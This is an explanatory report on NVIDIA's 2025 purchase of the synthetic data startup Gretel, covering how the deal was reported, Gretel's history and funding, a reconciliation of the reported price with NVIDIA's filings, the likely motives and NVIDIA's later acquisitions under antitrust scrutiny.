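# NVIDIA's acquisition of the synthetic data startup Gretel

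## What did NVIDIA buy, and how is the deal known?

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, bought Gretel in early 2025. Gretel was a startup in San Diego, California, that sold software for generating synthetic data, which is data that a computer program or model produces, usually to resemble or supplement data collected from the world. Developers used the software when they had too few real records to train or test an AI system, or when they couldn't use their records for privacy reasons.

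Wired first reported the acquisition on 19 March 2025, in *Nvidia Bets Big on Synthetic Data*. Two people with direct knowledge of the deal said NVIDIA had paid a nine-figure sum, above Gretel's last valuation of $320 million. Wired also reported that NVIDIA would take on Gretel's staff of about 80 and add its technology to NVIDIA's cloud services for AI developers. Spokespeople for both companies declined to comment.

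### One report, many headlines

Other outlets picked the story up within hours, but none of them had its own source. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025), a financial wire item from early that afternoon, credited Wired. NVIDIA again declined to comment to the agency, and Gretel and its investors did not reply in time. CRN got no answer from either company for *Nvidia Buys Synthetic Data Startup Gretel To Boost AI, LLMs* (2025), even though Gretel had a booth at NVIDIA's developer conference in San Jose that week. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires Gretel for $320M+ to strengthen AI training tools* (2025) discussed the reasons for the purchase only on the assumption that the report was right. For the first three weeks, the only public evidence for the deal was Wired's report, which relied on two anonymous people the magazine judged to be informed.

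The date of the deal is also somewhat uncertain. Wired reported on 19 March that NVIDIA "has acquired" Gretel but gave no date for the signing or closing, so the deal may have closed earlier. CRN gave 19 March as the completion date, but it credited Wired for that date. Later web pages, such as Signalbase's *NVIDIA Acquires Gretel* (2025) from April and Latif's *Nvidia Acquires Gretel to Enhance AI Training Data* (2025) from October, retell the March story and describe no second purchase.

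### What the companies have confirmed

Gretel made the first on-the-record statement about the deal, in a blog post dated 9 April 2025 by its chief executive, Ali Golshan, and his co-founders Alex Watson and John Myers. Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, summarises the post in *April 2025 Summaries* (2025), writing that Gretel "has joined NVIDIA" and that the three planned to combine Gretel's data generation with NVIDIA's computing and model customisation tools. "Joined" could describe either a purchase of the whole company or a deal in which NVIDIA hired the staff and licensed the software.

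NVIDIA itself has confirmed, without much publicity, that the deal was an acquisition. In *Alex Watson*, a short author biography on its developer website, NVIDIA writes that Watson joined in 2025 "with the acquisition of Gretel". The biography is undated, but NVIDIA probably wrote or updated it some time after the purchase, because it mentions Watson's work on OpenShell, NVIDIA software for running AI agents more safely. Around December 2025, Watson also wrote on the forum Hacker News that Gretel's team and technology were now part of NVIDIA.

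Other sources are also consistent with the acquisition. Gretel's former chief executive is now a senior director of AI software at NVIDIA and arrived in 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Ali Golshan*. NVIDIA's *Maarten Van Segbroeck* says that Gretel's former head of applied science now directs research on synthetic data and privacy, and NVIDIA's *Rebecca Kao* shows that Gretel's former head of marketing also joined the company. The venture capital firm Greylock, which first backed Gretel at the seed stage, lists the startup's status as "Acquired" in *Gretel*.

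The price has no such confirmation and is known only from Wired's two sources. The headcount has partial support. According to his biography, Watson led more than 50 people at Gretel, which is consistent with a total of about 80. But the biographies place only four named people at NVIDIA, so they don't show how many of the others joined.

NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator for the three months to 27 April 2025, records cash spent on acquisitions. Its note on goodwill (the part of a purchase price above the fair value of the identifiable net assets bought) does not name the acquired businesses. This is unsurprising, since any nine-figure price would be less than 2.5% of NVIDIA's $44.1 billion revenue for the quarter.

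### What NVIDIA sells

Most of NVIDIA's revenue comes from equipment for data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the data centre share at about 93% and attributes the revenue growth to demand for AI infrastructure.

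NVIDIA also supplies software and models to the developers who use its chips, and it already had synthetic data tools by the time of the deal. Wired mentions two. Omniverse Replicator, from 2022, generates physically accurate 3D data for training neural networks. Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, is a family of open models that generate training text for other language models. Gretel's products were more like Nemotron than Replicator, with more emphasis on tabular data and privacy.

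### Language models and the stages of training

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also lets it generate text. During training, the model receives a passage with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual next word or fragment. If the model gave the correct one a probability *p*, the penalty is usually −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this throughout the training text. To generate text, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

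The first and broadest round of this is pre-training. It uses very large, mixed collections of text, and it leaves the model with general knowledge and fluency but without much sense of what a user wants from it. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's skills and behaviour: following instructions, say, or working through a mathematics problem and checking the answer. The balance between the stages has been shifting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more computing power for pre-training continues to help too. (The report uses "post-training" broadly enough to include letting a finished model spend more computing power on each answer, which involves no further training.)

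Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. A model's developer does this as part of post-training, but an outside company can do it too. For example, a bank that wants a customer chatbot can fine-tune an open model on a few thousand examples of good answers to banking questions instead of pre-training its own. Wired reports that Gretel fine-tuned existing open models rather than building large ones from scratch, added privacy and safety features, and sold the result.

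Each of these stages needs a different kind of data. Pre-training needs text in bulk. Fine-tuning can use far less, but it needs examples of the exact task, and often nobody has any, or the only ones are in confidential files.

### Two examples of synthetic data

A hospital might keep a table of patients, with one row per person and columns for age, smoking, diagnosis and tumour size. This is called tabular data, and bank transactions are another common example. A generator can learn from the hospital's table and produce a new one, made up of patients who don't exist. If 40% of the real patients smoke, and smokers' tumours average 24 millimetres across against 18 for everyone else, both facts should hold at least approximately in a good synthetic table.

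A useful generator has to invent individuals while preserving the relations between columns, which is the difficult part. A program could shuffle each column separately and still match the share of smokers and the overall average tumour size. But smokers and non-smokers would then have tumours of about the same size, which would mislead a researcher using the table to study smoking.

The developers of the bank's chatbot want it to handle questions such as "My card works at home but not in Spain, have you blocked it?", but they may have few real ones on file, or none they are allowed to use. So they ask an LLM to write thousands, varying the product, the customer's mood and the spelling, and to draft an answer to each. They discard the poor examples and fine-tune the chatbot on the rest. NVIDIA describes a similar process for its own text generation, in which one model produces examples and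 another scores them so that the weak ones can be removed.

Anyone can test the synthetic patient table by comparing its statistics with those of the real table. The customer questions may have no original, so their quality depends on whether they resemble what customers will ask and whether the chatbot improves after training on them, which is harder to check in advance. People call both "synthetic data", which causes some confusion. Ana-Maria Cretu, who studies the privacy of synthetic data at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, told Wired that among people who work on LLMs the term has become a catch-all for ways of getting more training data.

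### Scarcity and privacy

Scarcity is one of the two main reasons people generate data. Cretu's example is a hospital that wants a model to track a certain cancer but has records from only 1,000 patients. Synthetic rows can enlarge the dataset, but if the generator was trained only on those 1,000 patients, even 50,000 synthetic rows will contain no new observations of the disease. Any bias in the original group will also tend to carry over unless somebody deliberately corrects it. The extra rows can still rebalance the data, for instance by adding cases from a group that the hospital rarely sees.

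LLM developers face a different kind of data shortage because they have already used so much of the public web. Wired cites a 2024 report from the Data Provenance Initiative at MIT, which found that websites were increasingly restricting the use of their content. Generating text is one way to get more data, and big developers were already doing it before NVIDIA bought Gretel. Meta, for example, had trained Llama 3 partly on data that Llama 2 produced.

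The other reason is privacy. A hospital may have all the records it needs but be unable to share them with a software supplier. If it can share a synthetic table instead, the supplier can use that to build and test its software. Cretu says this offers "some privacy protection". The protection is limited because a generator trained on real patient records can reproduce details from them. Health care providers, banks and government agencies are the obvious customers.

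Both problems can occur in one project. *Making it up carefully* (Robertson, 2026), an article for IBM, describes a San Antonio researcher, Wei Zhai, who wanted to simulate private homes in the city's hottest neighbourhood and find cheaper ways to cool them. There was little data on how such houses are built. Collecting it meant photographing and documenting people's homes inside and out, and residents were wary when Zhai proposed this in 2025.

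The two aims can also conflict. Somebody short of data wants synthetic records to keep as much detail from the real ones as possible, including rare cases. But rare cases are also the riskiest for privacy. A 34-year-old with an unusual tumour may be the only such patient the hospital has ever treated, so a synthetic record that closely matches hers could identify her.

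## What was Gretel, and what did NVIDIA pay for it?

Gretel began as a privacy company. Alex Watson, John Myers and Ali Golshan founded it in 2019 and wrote their first code late that year, Golshan said in Greylock's *Making Data Work*, an interview that appears to date from March 2022. All three came from the intelligence community and had since started companies that larger ones bought. Watson sold his, Harvest.ai, to Amazon in 2016, according to *The GitHub of Data* (Ramaswamy, 2020), a post by the Greylock partner who invested in Gretel. At Amazon, he worked with large cloud customers who wanted to train AI models but couldn't without exposing sensitive data. That experience gave him the idea for Gretel, according to AIM Research's *When It Comes to Synthetic Data*. The name refers to the trail of breadcrumbs in the fairy tale "Hansel and Gretel", because the founders wanted to stop people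 leaving digital breadcrumbs.

Some accounts add a fourth founder, Laszlo Bock, whom Ramaswamy knew from Google. socalTECH's *Gretel Gets Seed Funding For Data Sharing Startup* (2020) names all four, as does Ramaswamy, and Greylock still lists Bock as a co-founder and board member. But in the 2022 interview Golshan spoke of only two co-founders, Watson and Myers. Bock probably helped start the company and sat on its board without working there day to day. Watson was the first chief executive, and Golshan had replaced him by October 2021.

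### Funding

Gretel raised money three times in about 20 months, and then not again before the sale.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Estimated valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February–March 2020 | $3.5 million | Moonshots Capital | $25 million |
| Series A | October 2020 | $12 million | Greylock | $56 million |
| Series B | October 2021 | $50 million or $52.2 million | Anthos Capital | $312 million |

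The valuations come from *Gretel stock price*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge estimates valuations from the certificates of incorporation that companies file.

Sources disagree slightly about the total. Gretel's press release, *Gretel.ai Closes $50 Million Series B Round* (2021), gives $65.5 million, counting the last of the three rounds, the Series B, as $50 million. CRN rounds this to about $65 million. PitchBook, a database of private companies, puts the total above $67 million, and Forge gives $67.7 million. The gap between Gretel's figure and Forge's comes from the Series B, which Forge records as $52.2 million. Perhaps a few investors bought shares after Gretel announced the round.

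The "last valuation" of $320 million that Wired used as the floor for NVIDIA's price also seems to come from the Series B. Forge's estimate is a little lower, and a Spanish government startup directory's is slightly higher, at $335 million. So the benchmark was about three and a half years old when NVIDIA bought the company, and it followed a more than fivefold rise in Gretel's estimated value in the year before October 2021.

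### From privacy tools to data on request

Gretel released its first public test version in August or September 2020 (Ramaswamy and Golshan give different months). It released a second in the summer of 2021, when the service had a few thousand users, and made the product generally available in February 2022.

At that stage Gretel sold three tools. The first classified data, automatically finding and labelling sensitive fields. The second transformed data, for example by encrypting names or replacing them with codes, so that engineers could test software on data close to their company's live data. The third trained a neural network on a customer's dataset and generated new records that resembled it. Customers could use the tools separately or run all three in sequence. Gretel also published the core code of its generator, partly because customers kept asking how good the synthetic data was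 and the founders wanted outsiders to be able to check its quality.

Gretel's early customers had quite different problems. Golshan names Riot Games as one of the first. For the genomics company Illumina, Gretel worked on synthetic versions of genetic datasets with hundreds of thousands of columns. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to improve the detection of heart disease in women but had roughly ten times as much data on men, so Gretel's software generated extra records to make up some of the difference. Their problem was scarce data more than privacy, so Gretel was already working on both.

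Golshan also mentioned users who had no data at all and wanted to provide only a list of columns for the software to fill. Gretel addressed this need with Navigator, which generates a table from a plain-language description. The company made it widely available in June 2024. In one example, a bank could ask for millions of fictional customers with names, dates and account balances. Gretel had earlier released an open dataset of more than 100,000 synthetic examples for training models to turn questions into SQL, the query language most databases use.

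Much of the demand for Gretel's synthetic data was new. Golshan told Goldman (2024), in the Fortune profile *Companies crave fresh data to train AI models. This startup’s recipe?*, that the founders had never really thought about the world running out of training data. He called that "a ChatGPT moment". By 2024 he was presenting Gretel as a supplier to companies short of good data as well as those that couldn't share what they had.

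### Customers, partners and the business model

Gretel let developers start for free and charged by the amount of data they generated. They could use its online service or run the software on their own systems, which matters to a bank or hospital that doesn't want to upload its records. By 2024, its clients included the accounting firm EY, Google and the US Department of Justice.

The three largest cloud companies all helped to distribute the software:

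- **Amazon:** In late 2023 Gretel signed a collaboration agreement with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Selected companies got help from experts at both firms and exclusive access to Gretel's models.
- **Microsoft:** Around the same time Gretel joined Microsoft's Pegasus programme for startups and began selling through the Azure cloud marketplace.
- **Google:** Gretel sold through Google's cloud marketplace too, and in October 2024 the two companies made it easier to generate synthetic data inside BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets.

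It's hard to tell how much business this produced, because the only revenue figures are estimates in the Spanish directory: $1.3 million in 2021, $4.8 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023. Gretel claimed more than 150,000 developers. If the estimates are roughly right, it earned less than $60 per developer a year, so most of them presumably paid nothing.

Gretel kept its costs down by adapting other developers' open models. It raised less than $70 million in total, so it could hardly have afforded to build large models of its own. It could also switch to a better open model whenever somebody released one. But competitors could start from the same models, so Gretel's advantage had to come from what it built around them.

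In June 2024 Golshan said Gretel's next big move would be an exchange for synthetic data and models. A hospital group, for example, could train a generator on its own records, with a mathematical guarantee that the output was safe to share. Other companies would subscribe to the generator and pay for the data they drew from it, so the hospital group would earn money from its records without handing them over. Golshan argued that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would no longer have to negotiate a licence with every company whose data they wanted. He compared the opportunity to building the next Databricks or Snowflake, two of the largest data companies, or even the next OpenAI.

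Nine months later NVIDIA bought the company. Neither CRN nor SiliconANGLE mentions an exchange among Gretel's products at that point, so it may never have opened. A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the sale, since Golshan said in the same 2024 interview that Gretel had "about two years of runway", which would have lasted until mid-2026.

### Is the reported price plausible?

Wired's sources put the price in nine figures and above $320 million, which leaves a range of $320 million to just under $1 billion. At the bottom of that range NVIDIA paid:

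- at least 4.8 times the capital that investors had put in, using the $67 million total
- about $4 million for each of the roughly 80 employees
- about 37 times estimated revenue for 2023.

The last ratio is the least reliable, because it relies on an outside estimate and revenue had probably grown by 2025. But Gretel's sales alone would not explain a price like this, so NVIDIA was presumably paying mostly for the staff and technology.

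The returns for Gretel's investors depend heavily on how far the price exceeded the company's last valuation of $320 million. According to Forge, the Series B investors paid $1.50 a share and the seed investors $0.15. If NVIDIA paid only slightly more than $320 million, the Series B investors, who supplied most of the capital, roughly got their money back after three and a half years, while the seed investors made about ten times theirs. Both returns would be lower if Gretel issued many more shares to staff in the meantime, although the Series B investors had the right to take back their original investment instead of a share of the proceeds.

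### What NVIDIA's accounts show

NVIDIA's quarterly reports don't name Gretel in the financial statements or in the notes on goodwill and intangible assets, but they give combined totals for all of NVIDIA's acquisitions. The report published in May 2025 gives figures for the quarter to 27 April, and the next report gives figures for the half-year to 27 July. The middle column below shows the difference between the two.

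| $ million | Quarter to 27 April | Quarter to 27 July | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash spent on acquisitions, net of cash acquired | 383 | 294 | 677 |
| Increase in goodwill | 310 | 257 | 567 |
| Increase in acquisition-related intangible assets, before amortisation | 108 | 46 | 154 |
| Employee equity awards assumed | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The intangible assets are things NVIDIA could value separately from goodwill, such as software and customer contracts. The equity awards are stock options or share grants that employees of the acquired companies had partly earned when NVIDIA took them over. The $22 million counts towards the price even though NVIDIA didn't pay it in cash.

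NVIDIA's acquisition spending appears consistent with the reported price of slightly over $320 million. The company spent $383 million on acquisitions in the quarter, up from $39 million in the same quarter a year earlier. If Gretel accounted for the reported price, about $63 million was left for everything else NVIDIA bought.

However, NVIDIA was reportedly buying another startup, Lepton AI, at the same time. Lepton rented out computing power for training and running AI models, had about 20 employees, and had raised an $11 million seed round. In late March, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia close to acquiring AI cloud provider Lepton AI in nine-figure deal* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that the two companies were in advanced talks, at a price that could reach several hundred million dollars. By 9 April, TechNode, also citing The Information, had reported that the deal was done at that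 price and that both of Lepton's founders were already at NVIDIA.

These numbers can't all be right if both deals closed by 27 April and NVIDIA paid for both in cash. Even if "several hundred million" for Lepton means only $200 million, the two purchases cost at least $520 million, $137 million more than NVIDIA spent on all acquisitions in the quarter. If Lepton cost $300 million, the gap is $237 million.

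Part of the gap could arise because NVIDIA's total is "net of cash acquired". If NVIDIA paid $320 million for a company with $20 million in the bank, it would record $300 million. Gretel probably had money left, given what Golshan had said about its runway. But even if Gretel still held half of all the money it had raised, and Lepton had spent none of its seed round, the two deals would still exceed the total by more than $90 million.

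### Possible explanations

**One of the deals may have closed later**, which would be the simplest explanation. NVIDIA spent $677 million over the half-year, enough to cover $320 million for Gretel and up to $357 million for Lepton. Journalists often report an acquisition when the companies have only signed an agreement, and payment may follow weeks later. Lepton looks like the better candidate for a late closing, because CRN, citing Wired, reported the Gretel deal as completed on 19 March, while Lepton was still said to be in advanced talks a week later. NVIDIA (2025) listed a new service called DGX Cloud Lepton in its results for the quarter, so it was using the Lepton name by 28 May, but this doesn't show when it paid for the company. The Gretel deal could also have closed before the quarter began on 27 January, although NVIDIA would then have kept the purchase quiet for almost two months.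 Any other acquisitions in the half-year would also have had to come out of the $677 million.

**The reported prices may include retention pay.** Buyers of startups often promise the staff large sums if they stay for several years. US accounting rules usually treat this as pay, not as part of the purchase price, so it would appear in neither the acquisition line nor goodwill. But the people who tell a journalist what a deal is worth may well include it. NVIDIA's results show no sign of a large cash payment of this kind. Acquisition-related operating costs, which include some compensation, were $37 million in the quarter, down from $43 million the quarter before. Retention pay in NVIDIA shares would be much harder to spot, because a $100 million package spread over four years would account for only about $6 million of the quarter's $1.47 billion in stock-based compensation.

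NVIDIA probably didn't pay the startups' owners any of the price in its own shares. Its statement of shareholders' equity lists no shares issued to buy companies in either quarter. The only equity NVIDIA ties to acquisitions is the $22 million in employee awards.

NVIDIA may have deferred some of the payment, but probably not as much as $200 million. When buyers hold back part of the price or make it depend on later results, they generally still have to estimate that amount at closing and include it in the price, which increases goodwill. In the first quarter, NVIDIA's goodwill and acquisition-related intangible assets together rose by $418 million, while cash and employee awards came to $405 million. Taxes and other items could shift that comparison by some tens of millions of dollars, enough to hide a modest deferred payment.

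The reported prices may have been too high. Both come from anonymous sources, and Lepton's was first reported during the talks, when the final terms may not have been settled. Lepton's price is also the stranger of the two. Even at $200 million, NVIDIA would have paid $10 million per employee and about 18 times the seed round, compared with $4 million and 4.8 times for Gretel. That is possible, since Lepton's founders had helped develop PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for building AI models. But if one of the figures is inflated or includes a lot of retention pay, it is more likely to be Lepton's.

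The filings don't show whether the explanation is a later closing, retention pay or an inflated report, and more than one of these could be true. A late closing for Lepton seems the most likely, mainly because both sets of sources could then be right.

The accounts are more useful for setting an upper limit. If the Gretel deal closed in the quarter to 27 April, NVIDIA can't have spent more than $383 million on it, net of Gretel's own cash. The maximum rises to about $440 million if we add a generous $33 million for that cash and assume that all $22 million of the employee awards went to Gretel's staff. That excludes any retention pay or deferred payments. So the price was probably much closer to the bottom of Wired's range than the top.

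## Why would a chipmaker buy a data company?

Neither company gave a reason for the deal when Wired reported it. In an April 2025 blog post, Gretel's founders explained how they would combine the two companies' products, but not why NVIDIA paid more than $320 million for Gretel instead of building the same tools itself. Any account of the motives is therefore an inference, though some accounts are much better supported than others.

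### What NVIDIA could already do

NVIDIA had been generating data for years before it bought Gretel. Its Omniverse Replicator, from 2022, produces images that developers use to train robots and other machines that rely on cameras. A developer builds a 3D scene, such as a warehouse, and the software renders it thousands of times while varying the lighting, camera angle and positions of the objects. Because the software placed every object, it can label each image exactly, down to which pixels belong to a pallet. People labelling photographs by hand are slower and make mistakes.

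NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, is a family of models for producing synthetic text. One model writes examples and another scores them for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. NVIDIA had already used this method on its own model. "Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report" states that more than 98% of the data used in the model's alignment stage, a part of post-training, was synthetic. People had annotated only about 20,000 examples.

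NVIDIA was already in the field before it bought Gretel, but neither of its synthetic data tools could take a hospital's patient table and produce a shareable version with a mathematical limit on what it revealed. Developers using Nemotron-4 340B also had to write the prompts and build the filtering themselves, whereas Gretel's Navigator took a plain-language description and returned a table. The case that NVIDIA bought Gretel to fill these gaps is fairly strong, because it is based on what each company was selling at the time.

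In his keynote at NVIDIA's March 2025 conference, chief executive Jensen Huang had also just listed three problems the company focuses on, the first being how and where to create the data for training AI. AIwire's *Nvidia's Strategic Acquisitions Signal Push Toward Full-Stack AI Control* (2025) connects this remark to the Gretel deal. But Huang went on to talk about robotics, where developers need simulated scenes, whereas Gretel made text and tables. His remark shows that data was a priority for NVIDIA but does little to explain why it wanted Gretel in particular.

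### Does generated data sell chips?

A more cynical explanation is that synthetic data creates demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that NVIDIA sells for AI. Huang came close to making this argument when he told the conference that synthetic data and AI systems training each other would increase the size of models and the amount of data, and that "we’re going to have to build even bigger GPUs".

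The argument is that better tools would lead developers to generate more data, which requires running a large model, usually on NVIDIA's chips. Developers would then need more computing power to train on the new data, so they would buy or rent more chips.

Generating synthetic data with a large language model can take roughly 14 times as much computing as one round of training a small model on it. A model needs about two operations per parameter (an internal number that training adjusts) to generate one token (a word or word fragment), and about six to train on one. A model with 340 billion parameters therefore uses about 680 billion operations to generate a token, while a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 48 billion to train on it. Using another large model to score the results adds to the computing needed to produce the data.

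Most of these datasets are small, so generating them would create little demand for chips. Suppose a bank generates 10,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each for its chatbot. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, can perform about a thousand trillion operations per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, one chip would finish the job in about nine and a half hours. Generating a trillion tokens, enough to matter in pre-training, would occupy about 215 chips for a year. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $6.5 million. NVIDIA's data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $6.5 million every eight minutes.

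The indirect effect could be much larger, because if a shortage of data is holding developers back, fixing it lets them train bigger models. Doubling both the data and the size of the model takes about four times as much computing. But Gretel's customers mostly wanted data for fine-tuning and testing, and that does little to relieve a shortage of pre-training data. Synthetic data can also reduce demand for chips, since a small model trained on well-chosen examples may replace a large one that costs more to run.

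Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the net effect, either for Gretel's tools or for synthetic data in general. NVIDIA clearly spends money to support demand for its chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) puts NVIDIA's spending on shares of partners and customers at more than $70 billion for the year to January 2026, and notes criticism that some of these deals are circular because NVIDIA is investing in its own customers. Supporting chip demand is therefore a plausible motive as a general strategy, but it looks like a weak reason to buy Gretel in particular.

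A better argument is that Gretel could help NVIDIA a little with keeping customers, rather than selling them more. The large cloud companies are developing cheaper AI chips of their own, as AIwire notes, and customers who depend on NVIDIA's software have a reason not to switch. However, NVIDIA has since released Gretel's core product as open-source software, which makes it harder to tie customers to one brand of chip.

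### People and software for NVIDIA's own models

By the time of the deal, NVIDIA was a heavy user of the kind of software Gretel made. It was training its own language models, the Nemotron family, and synthetic data made up 98% of the data in one post-training stage. AIwire describes NVIDIA as a company that doesn't build or sell proprietary language models but supports the developers who do, which is true only because NVIDIA gives its models away.

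Gretel's staff of about 80 had also spent five years working on the details of generating data, such as checking quality and protecting privacy. NVIDIA could have hired such people one at a time, but buying Gretel brought in a team that already worked together, along with its code. Several of Gretel's leaders now hold senior posts at NVIDIA, and the company has used Gretel's tools in building its own models. This is good evidence that NVIDIA wanted the team and its code, though it may not have planned these uses before the purchase.

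NVIDIA has since made or considered other deals that fit the same explanation. In November 2026 it was in advanced talks to buy Inception, a two-year-old developer of language models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million*. Inception's models start from random noise and refine many tokens at once, which is faster than writing one token after another, as most language models do. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying the report, adds that Inception's three founders would probably join NVIDIA and that their team might work on Nemotron (*消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception*, 2026).

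### Customers who can't share their records

Gretel also gave NVIDIA a product for hospitals, banks and governments that can't share their records. If their lawyers won't release the records, they may never start an AI project or buy the chips for one. Gretel already had at least one such customer, the US Department of Justice.

NVIDIA had a commercial reason to want a broader customer base. In the year to January 2026 one direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue and another for 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*. (NVIDIA's direct customers include companies that build servers for others, so the chips may end up with a wider group than these figures suggest.)

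The evidence for this motive is circumstantial but reasonably good. NVIDIA lacked a tool for private tables, Gretel's business had started with them, and NVIDIA kept that part, which became NeMo Safe Synthesizer. NVIDIA later bought two other companies that work with businesses' own records. Illumex, which it bought in February 2026, makes software that works out what the fields in a company's databases mean. Kumo AI's models use business data to predict, for example, which customers will leave or default on a loan, without extra training for each question.

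The best-supported reasons for the purchase are that NVIDIA wanted to fill gaps in its products and to gain a skilled team. These may be much the same reason, since the people who had built Gretel were the ones who could fill those gaps.

### NVIDIA's other purchases

Gretel was a small deal in a long series of NVIDIA acquisitions. The entries below for Run:ai, Illumex and Kumo AI draw on *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (Goldman, 2026).

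| Date | Company | Form and status in early December 2026 | Price | What it added or would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Run:ai | Purchase, closed December 2024 | $700 million | Software for sharing GPUs among many jobs |
| March 2025 | Gretel | Purchase, completed | Above $320 million, reported | Synthetic data tools |
| April 2025 | Lepton AI | Purchase, completed according to press reports | Several hundred million dollars, reported | A service for renting GPUs |
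| June 2025 | CentML | Purchase, completed | Not disclosed | Software that makes models cheaper to run |
| December 2025 | Groq | Licence with hiring, under investigation | $17 billion | Chips for running finished models |
| February 2026 | Illumex | Purchase, completed | Not disclosed | Software for interpreting company data |
| May 2026 | Kumo AI | Purchase, reported but not announced | Not disclosed | Models that make predictions from business data |
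| September 2026 | Hugging Face | Purchase agreed, not closed | $12.93 billion | The main site for sharing open models and datasets |
| October 2026 | Reflection AI | Early talks, no reported outcome | None agreed | Open models for coding and agents |
| November 2026 | Inception | Advanced talks, no reported completion | At least $500 million, reported | Faster language models |

Most of the companies NVIDIA bought around the time of the Gretel deal, in 2024 and 2025, worked on getting more out of GPUs or renting them out. Gretel was the first on this list to deal mainly with data, and most of the later deals involve data or models. This pattern fits a company moving from chips into the software that runs on them.

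NVIDIA's annual filing records a price for the Groq deal of $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag, though journalists often give it as $20 billion. In return, NVIDIA got a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology and hired several executives, including the founder, but didn't buy the company.

Licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff appeals to a buyer that regulators are watching. The parties must report a large merger to the authorities, who can try to block it, while a licence and some job offers look like ordinary business. NVIDIA may use this approach again. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has already invested $800 million in Reflection AI, and that one option in their talks is to hire the staff and license the technology, which could avoid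 a long review.

The US Justice Department is examining whether NVIDIA chose this structure for its Groq deal to escape review. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this would be hard to prove, because merger law generally concerns whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. NVIDIA calls the deal an example of the American system working as designed.

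NVIDIA's own accounts somewhat weaken that defence. The company recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill on the Groq deal, which means it treated the deal as the purchase of a business, since goodwill arises under US accounting rules only when a company acquires one. This doesn't settle the legal question, because accountants and competition lawyers use different tests.

### One supplier for everything

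Hugging Face makes the competition concern much more serious. Developers use the site to share more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. If the purchase closes, NVIDIA will own the leading AI chips, tools for generating training data, a family of models and the place where much of the field finds its models and data. (The price, $12,930,300,000, is presumably a joke, as 129303 is the Unicode number of the hugging face emoji.)

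The Justice Department is asking whether NVIDIA's Hugging Face deal would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). NVIDIA expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

One worry is that NVIDIA could favour its own products, for example by making its models easier to find or by supporting rival chips less well. Another is that it would learn early what developers want. *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) cites an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who said NVIDIA would be able to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the trade press does, and could design chips accordingly. NVIDIA's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested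 in Hugging Face and will get some of the money from the sale, but they will have to rely on NVIDIA to host the models that run on their chips.

NVIDIA says Hugging Face will stay open. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang promises that developers won't need NVIDIA's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it, and that it will keep supporting other companies' hardware, clouds and models. He also points out that NVIDIA is the site's largest contributor of open models and data.

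The promise addresses the crudest danger, that NVIDIA might lock rivals out, but not the subtler ones. Huang sets no time limit on it, names no outside body to enforce it, and doesn't say what NVIDIA will do with data about how people use the site. Running the site gives NVIDIA more power than contributing to it does, since the company's 250 or so datasets are about 0.05% of the total.

Gretel adds only slightly to this. Its sales were tiny, and competitors could build similar tools from the same open models. The clearest potential losers were Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design AI chips and had helped distribute Gretel's software. After March 2025 that software belonged to a rival chipmaker, but the three companies had the money and skills to replace it.

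### Did anyone review the Gretel deal?

No authority has announced a review of the Gretel purchase. The Justice Department's wider investigation of NVIDIA covers Run:ai, Groq and SchedMD, a maker of supercomputer scheduling software that NVIDIA bought in 2025, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that also draws on Reuters. The article doesn't mention Gretel. Officials are also asking whether NVIDIA offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The investigation began under President Biden and is not evidence of wrongdoing.

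NVIDIA and Gretel may have had to report their deal to the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. The basic threshold for reporting a merger was $126.4 million for deals that closed on or after 21 February 2025, and Gretel's reported price was more than twice that.

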